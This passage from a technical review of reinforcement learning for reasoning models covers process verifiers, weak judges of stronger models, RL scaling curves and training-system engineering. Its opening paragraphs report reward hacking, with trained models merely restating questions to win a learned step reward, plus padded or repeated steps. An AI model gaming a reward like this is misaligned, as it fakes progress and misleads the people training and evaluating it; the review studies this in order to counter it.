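They also had a serious problem with learned rewards, because the model in training can exploit them. When they rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it. Restating the question scored well because a strong prover can succeed from a restated question. *SophiaVL-R1* (2025) warns of similar tricks, such as repeating valid steps or adding empty ones. Rewarding progress removes the incentive in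 principle, because an empty step doesn't change the chance of success. But the verifier only estimates progress, and a model can learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

The more reliable defence is to keep learned judges out of training wherever a program can check the answer. DeepSeek-R1's training used only outcome rewards, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its reasoning models also learn from step scores. For subjects without exact answers, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes RL with a generative verifier that is given a reference answer. Such a verifier should be harder to fool than a judge given only the solution, but someone has to supply the reference answer.

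Reasoning models have also made automatic step labels less useful. *Athena* (2025) reports that when a distilled R1 model finished solutions from each intermediate step, over 98% of the steps counted as correct. Like an overly strong prover, the model usually recovered from wrong steps, so those counted as correct too.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) returned to human labels but needed far fewer of them. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write long checks of solutions whose steps people had already marked. They then fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 checks that agreed with the human marks at every step, which took about 8,000 labels in all. The resulting 14-billion-parameter verifier found errors more accurately than a classifier built on the same model and trained on 712,000 labels.

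It also transferred better to other subjects, beating the classifier by 8% on graduate-level physics and 4.5% on programming. The physics test had only 86 questions, so that lead is about seven questions at most. The classifier's physics score also fell sharply when it chose among 32 solutions. This drop is more telling than the lead, and suggests that the classifier rated some wrong solutions too highly.

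Khalifa and colleagues also improved on the 2024 method for producing training data. Training on checks filtered by their verdict on every step produced a much better verifier than training on almost twice as many checks filtered only by their final verdict. The verifier still has weaknesses. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and after marking one step wrong, it is more likely to reject later steps.

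### One model that solves and verifies

Older RL algorithms train a second network, the value function, to predict the reward a rollout will earn. This network can also serve as a verifier. Popular methods for language models, such as GRPO, drop it to save memory and instead compare each rollout's reward with its group's average. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) restored the ability to verify without adding a second network. Agarwal and Hosseini conceived the project.

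RL already produces many solutions marked right or wrong. Sareen and colleagues trained the model on these to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, while RL continued to train it to solve problems. The combined objective is J_RL + λJ_verify, where λ sets the weight on verification. At answer time, the model reads each of its solutions and produces a single word, which avoids most of the computation that Singhi and colleagues had measured.

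The paper's abstract claims a gain of over 20% on MATH. In the direct comparison with ordinary RL, the gain was 4% with 512 samples, although the method reached a given accuracy with up to 32 times less compute. These experiments used a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. In another test, Sareen and colleagues attached the trained verifier to the original model, which solved 34.1% of problems in one attempt, compared with 58.6% after RL. With enough samples, using the verifier to select answers brought the original model close to the RL-trained one.

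Combining solving and verification can also do harm. Under GRPO, raising λ improved verification accuracy from about 50% to 80% but cut solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. Leave-one-out PPO, a different RL algorithm, balanced the two much better.

It is less clear whether today's models need a separate verification step. Kumar describes models such as R1 as making attempts, checking them and backtracking within one long answer. If those internal checks are good enough, an external verifier will find few remaining errors. Evidence from 2025 suggests that external verification still helps somewhat. With a small distilled R1 model on AIME 2024, Sareen and colleagues' method scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as the baselines. For QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, Singhi and colleagues found that judging improved on voting's best AIME 2025 score by only 2.5%, using 16 times the compute. On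 that 30-problem exam, the gain is less than one problem on average. Both models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and the need for an external verifier may have shrunk further since.

### Judges weaker than the model

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, including Agarwal, 2024) tested whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one by watching two copies of it debate. On every task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser in such comparisons argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

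## What reinforcement learning adds after o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and how it scales

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI also published two plots, which Lambert (2026) showed again at Cornell in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. One shows o1's accuracy on AIME rising with the compute used for training, and the other shows it rising with the compute used for answering. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. That October, Khatri and colleagues, including Agarwal, wrote that o1 had established the value of large-scale RL for long reasoning, but that OpenAI had released no details of the training. They credited DeepSeek with the first comprehensive study and noted that its method needed neither learned reward models nor tree search.

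RL compute budgets were growing quickly. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by RL alone, and OpenAI raised its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. But there was no established public method for predicting the results of such a run.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues proposed this formula for the score R after C GPU-hours of training:

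R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the run's score approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The score comes from 1,000 maths problems held back from the training set, each of which the model attempted 16 times after every 100 training steps.

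For example, two invented recipes might both start at 0.20 with a steepness of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 500 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe one | Recipe two |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Ceiling | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A team that compared the recipes at 250 GPU-hours would choose recipe two, but no amount of compute would bring it to the 0.52 that recipe one scores at 4,000. Khatri and colleagues warn in their ICLR slides that you "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer".

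### The ScaleRL recipe

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues first compared options in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe they named ScaleRL. It contains no new methods. Its main parts are:

- The GPUs that write rollouts and the GPUs that train on them work at the same time, up to eight updates apart.
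- The loss function, CISPO, limits how much any single token can count in an update.
- The model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities, uses 32-bit arithmetic.
- The trainer skips any problem on which all 16 attempts earn the same reward, since such a problem has nothing to teach. It permanently drops problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time.
- When the reasoning runs too long, the system inserts a sentence announcing that time is up, and the model has to answer.

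ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of the recipes Khatri and colleagues adapted from DeepSeek, Mistral, MiniMax and the DAPO project. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of rollouts hit the length limit and were cut off. They advise monitoring this share, because training usually broke down once it reached 10–15%.

How much each part matters is less clear. Adding 32-bit arithmetic to an early version of the recipe raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But when Khatri and colleagues removed one part at a time from the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error every time, and the removals mainly affected speed. They keep the parts anyway as a precaution, and 32-bit arithmetic helped again on a larger model. Some of the low ceilings in the early comparisons probably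 reflect unstable training, which can be fixed in several ways.

Scaling up the run raised the ceiling more dependably. Allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and so did using a larger batch. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the small model using a sixth as much RL compute.

### How good the forecast is

In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, extrapolated the curve to 100,000, and then let the run continue. The results followed the predicted curve closely.

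This was an easier test than it sounds. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours. On this curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. At most three percentage points remained to be predicted, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. The forecast for Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, covered a somewhat larger share of the total gain. The choice of curve still mattered. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, put the small model's ceiling at a perfect 1.0 when fitted to the same data.

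They also trained ScaleRL from scratch three times to measure the noise, in line with Agarwal's 2021 work on evaluation, and settled on an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling. These runs were much shorter than the 100,000-hour one.

Nathan Lambert, then at the non-profit laboratory Ai2, called it "the first definitive paper on scaling RL" in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025). He considers these curves less fundamental than the scaling laws for pre-training. Developers use the pre-training laws to choose how to configure a run too large to try out first, whereas the RL curves mainly help them decide which algorithm to keep running. Lambert also wanted to know how the results depend on the data and the base model. His team had found that an 8-billion-parameter model could learn to solve most problems like those in this training set from simple fine-tuning on worked reasoning. A year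 later, in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) listed scaling laws for RL among the field's "vastly underexplored" questions.

One of the few outside checks came in October 2026. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted the sigmoid, and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They compared the sigmoid with a simpler rule in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, with no ceiling. Both matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a run on maths alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while a run on maths and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning tests. So a fitted ceiling is weak evidence of where scores will level off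 until their improvement has visibly begun to slow.

### A simple algorithm and difficult engineering

By the time of his 2026 workshop talk, Agarwal was using the same curves to plan runs at Periodic Labs on models with more than a trillion parameters. He argues in the talk that the core algorithm is simple and the hard part is the engineering that makes it work reliably at that size. He jokes that beginners and experts both just do more of whatever works, while everyone in between argues about PPO versus GRPO, clipping rules and 32-bit arithmetic. His own paper, however, used thousands of GPU-hours to test those choices and found that some of them matter.

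Much of the difficulty comes from *train-inference mismatch*. An RL system for language models uses two programs, a fast one that generates the rollouts and another that computes the updates. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, sometimes at different precision, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. Agarwal shows tokens whose probabilities differ by as much as 0.4. The update formula assumes that the model being trained generated the text, which is not strictly true when the probabilities differ. He calls this mismatch a silent killer because a run can look healthy for a long time and then collapse.

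The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest open models. A small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can make the router choose a different expert, so entirely different weights process the token. *Router replay* prevents this by recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing those choices during training.

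Agarwal reports that router replay raised the effective sample size on Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σρ)² / Σρ² where ρ is the weight on each sample, estimates how many perfectly matched samples a mismatched batch is equivalent to. Replay requires extra infrastructure and slows the system down, although he says Periodic's version is about 60% faster than the standard one. His team also traced some of the mismatch to Nvidia's software, where two attention routines that should have given identical results did not. This discrepancy made the mismatch on Kimi-K2 four times worse.

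If a system generates a batch of rollouts and trains on it before starting the next batch, most of its GPUs sit idle until the longest rollout ends. Agarwal prefers PipelineRL, a method from ServiceNow that ScaleRL also uses. Whenever a rollout finishes, the system starts a rollout for another prompt. When new weights are ready, it pauses, loads them and continues the unfinished rollouts from where they stopped. Interconnects reports that this increases throughput more than fourfold.

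The price is stale data, since a long rollout may contain tokens from several versions of the model. The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution by

ρ = (probability under the model being trained) / (probability when the token was sampled)

A token that had a 10% chance when sampled and has a 50% chance now counts five times. This ratio corrects for both staleness and mismatch, because both change the probabilities. But a few tokens can have very large ratios. One that goes from 0.1% to 40% would count 400 times and could outweigh the rest of the batch.

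CISPO deals with this by capping ρ. Khatri and colleagues found that caps of 4, 5 and 8 worked equally well, whereas small changes to DAPO's clipping threshold changed the ceiling. That supports Agarwal's rule that an algorithm that is hard to tune isn't worth using at scale. At Periodic he has chosen an even simpler method, REINFORCE with importance sampling and a mask that leaves out any token with a large mismatch. He says the mask usually removes less than 0.02% of tokens, or fewer than two in a 10,000-token rollout. In the Kimi-K2 run he shows, the mismatch stayed level during training with the mask.

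### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

It is still unclear what RL teaches a model. In 2025 Yang Yue and others compared models' coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, before and after RL. The trained models had higher coverage when N was small, but the base models overtook them when N was large. One interpretation is that RL mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

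Coverage can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. On a test of two problems, a base model might solve problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 1%. If RL raises the rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero, average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Agarwal disagrees, citing Periodic's first RL task, which was to identify the crystalline materials in a sample from its X-ray diffraction pattern. He shows that the best-of-N score starts at around 63%. During training, the average score climbs to that level, and the best-of-N score also rises. He concludes that RL is teaching the model to solve problems it couldn't solve at all before.

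The plot isn't enough to apply Yue's test, because the result depends on N and Agarwal says only that best-of-N covers "multiple samples". If RL raises a problem's success rate from 1% to 10%, coverage over 16 attempts rises from 15% to 81%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. A proper test would give the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts and check whether it catches up.

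Cheng and colleagues ran that comparison with 1,024 attempts on two model families. In most cases, particularly in maths, RL raised single-attempt accuracy and lowered coverage, as Yue had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL on maths problems raised Qwen's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

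They also sorted solutions by strategy. After RL, Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that those strategies are new. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, RL can widen coverage just by making rare strategies more common.

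In *Harnessing Additional Feedback in LLM Post-Training*, Song reports that a model in RL training eventually solves fewer questions than the base model. He also finds that when the model's answers to one question become less varied, its answers to other questions do too. Questions the model never solves produce no learning signal of their own, so training on other questions must be narrowing the model's answers to them. To counter this, Song adds a bonus for final answers the model has seldom given before. With some adjustment, the bonus slowed the loss of variety and raised peak accuracy.

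ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and others, supports Agarwal's view. They trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported that its coverage grew. Xumeng Wen and others found that the comparison can change if a correct final answer counts only when the reasoning behind it is also correct. Their stricter standard is reasonable, because some of the base models' coverage at very large N must be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

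The evidence so far favours a modest version of Agarwal's claim, that RL can increase the share of problems a model solves within a realistic number of attempts, mostly on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. X-ray analysis may well be one of those tasks. His plot doesn't establish the stronger claim that the model "couldn't" solve those problems before RL.

### Experiments as the reward

Agarwal chose X-ray analysis because he thinks AI companies are applying RL to the wrong problems. Most train on maths and code and hope that science will benefit later. He would train directly on scientific problems and base the reward on real measurements. Cheng and colleagues' results give him some support, since the same maths training moved Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many other tasks.

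The X-ray task is a sensible place to start because expert crystallographers now do much of this work by hand, which would hold up a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments. Agarwal calls the task "weakly verifiable". The model proposes a list of materials, and a physics-based fitting procedure checks whether they would produce the observed pattern. A good fit is strong evidence but not proof, because peaks from different materials overlap and the instrument adds noise. Even so, he reports that the training curves look much like those for maths and code. His earlier runs, which started from a weaker open model, also passed Kimi K2.6 early in training, but the result is less impressive because Kimi K2.6 had no training on Periodic's data.

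Agarwal calls the next step, proposing experiments, the "holy grail". Rewards for these proposals arrive slowly. A neural network that approximates the physics can score a proposal in minutes, a simulation may take hours, and making the material takes many hours. If the trainer updates the model every ten minutes and an experiment takes eight hours, the rollout is 48 updates old when its reward comes back, whereas ScaleRL allowed a gap of eight updates. Experiments are also scarce, so he expects data efficiency to become a serious concern again.

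*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, May 2026), which he co-supervised, presents a way to learn more from each attempt by alternating ordinary RL with a search for better prompts. Every six RL steps, a second language model reads the rollouts, including any error messages, and suggests changes to the prompt. RL then continues with several of the best prompts at once. The method matched RL's best score in a third of the steps on two tasks, predicting a program's output and checking facts across several documents, and 1.4 times faster on maths. These step counts exclude the rollouts used for the prompt search. The fitted ceilings were also higher, by 4.4 points on program output, 7.7 on fact checking and 2.9 on maths.

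In the same experiments, RL on one task made it harder for a model to learn the next, a problem that can't be seen in the scaling curves. After RL on maths, a Qwen3 model could no longer learn the fact-checking task, and its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps. A model trained on maths with the combined method learned it nearly as well as the base model did. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the task every 200 steps, RL alone gained 2.6 points on the second task, compared with 21.3 for the combined method. Periodic can avoid some of this by starting again from each new open model, but an AI scientist that has to move from one kind of experiment to the next would have this problem.
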